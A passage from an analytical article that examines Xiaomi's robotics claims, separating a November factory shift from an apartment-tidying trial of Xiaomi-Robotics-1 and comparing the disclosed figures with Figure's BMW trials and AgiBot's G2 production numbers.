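In their reports on Xiaomi's November announcement, IT Home and Gasgoo's *Xiaomi Discloses Dual-Line Robotics Progress* (2026) mention Xiaomi-Robotics-1 only in connection with the staff apartments. Neither names a model for the factory. In March, Lei had credited progress with the factory robots to Xiaomi-Robotics-0, TechNode reported.

The eight-hour shift and the apartment trial are easy to confuse because Xiaomi released both stories on the same day, at a conference in Wuzhen that had just given its robotics team a technology prize for its robot control model. Maxam's article also covers both, though it describes the apartment trial as "beyond the factory floor". Xiaomi-Robotics-1 may still have been used in the factory, but Xiaomi was promoting the model and the shift together, and would have had good reason to say so if the model had made the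 shift possible.

The apartment trial is new evidence about the model itself. QbitAI reports that a robot on a wheeled base tidied three shared rooms in a single uncut 32-minute shot, completing more than 50 small tasks, or roughly one every 38 seconds. It swept crumbs off a table into a dustpan, straightened cushions and put away cups and magazines, then looked around for anything it had missed.

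A robot that had to complete each of 50 tasks on the first try would need a 98.6% success rate per task to have an even chance of finishing them all. In the household test in July, the model completed 75% of its attempts. The two figures are not comparable, because many of the apartment tasks were smaller and the robot could check its work.

The trial also involved much more preparation. Xiaomi built a planning system on top of the pre-trained model, identified more than 20 skills the apartments required and taught the model to recognise over 1,000 household objects. The extra training used several hundred hours of data, including recordings in which people pushed the robot or took over from it. The trial therefore shows what the model can do after a team has prepared it for a particular building, rather than out of the box. As with the suitcase video, one film doesn't show how often the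 robot succeeds.

### What other robot makers disclose

Figure's trials at BMW are the closest parallel to Xiaomi's panel sorting. QbitAI argues that Xiaomi has an advantage over Figure, because BMW can lend Figure a workstation but is unlikely to open its production data to an outside company. Xiaomi owns its factory, so it can connect its robots directly to the software that schedules the parts.

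The same arrangement gives outsiders one less check on the published numbers. BMW can contradict Figure if a number is wrong, whereas Xiaomi makes the robots, runs the factory and supplies all the numbers. It also has no customer's secrets to protect, so it could publish more.

AgiBot, another Chinese robot maker, has published much more about one of its own deployments. A press release carried by the Australian news agency AAP gives figures for its G2 robot on a production line:

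| | Xiaomi, November shift | AgiBot G2 |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 8 hours | Over 140 hours in total |
| Output | Station's demand met, no number given | Up to 310 units an hour, about 3,000 a shift |
| Time per operation | Not given | 19 to 20 seconds |
| Success rate | Not given | Over 99.9% |
| Lost time | Two charges, length not given | Below 4% |
| Human help | None | "Minimal" |

AgiBot's numbers come from its own publicity, as Xiaomi's do, and describe a different job, so they don't show that its robot is better. But unlike Xiaomi, AgiBot gives enough numbers about its shifts to check them against each other. At 19 to 20 seconds per operation, a robot would complete about 185 operations an hour, not the 310 AgiBot reports. The G2 may handle more than one unit at a time, or the higher figure may cover more than one robot. At 310 an hour, 3,000 units would take nearly ten hours,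 so the shifts may be longer than eight hours.
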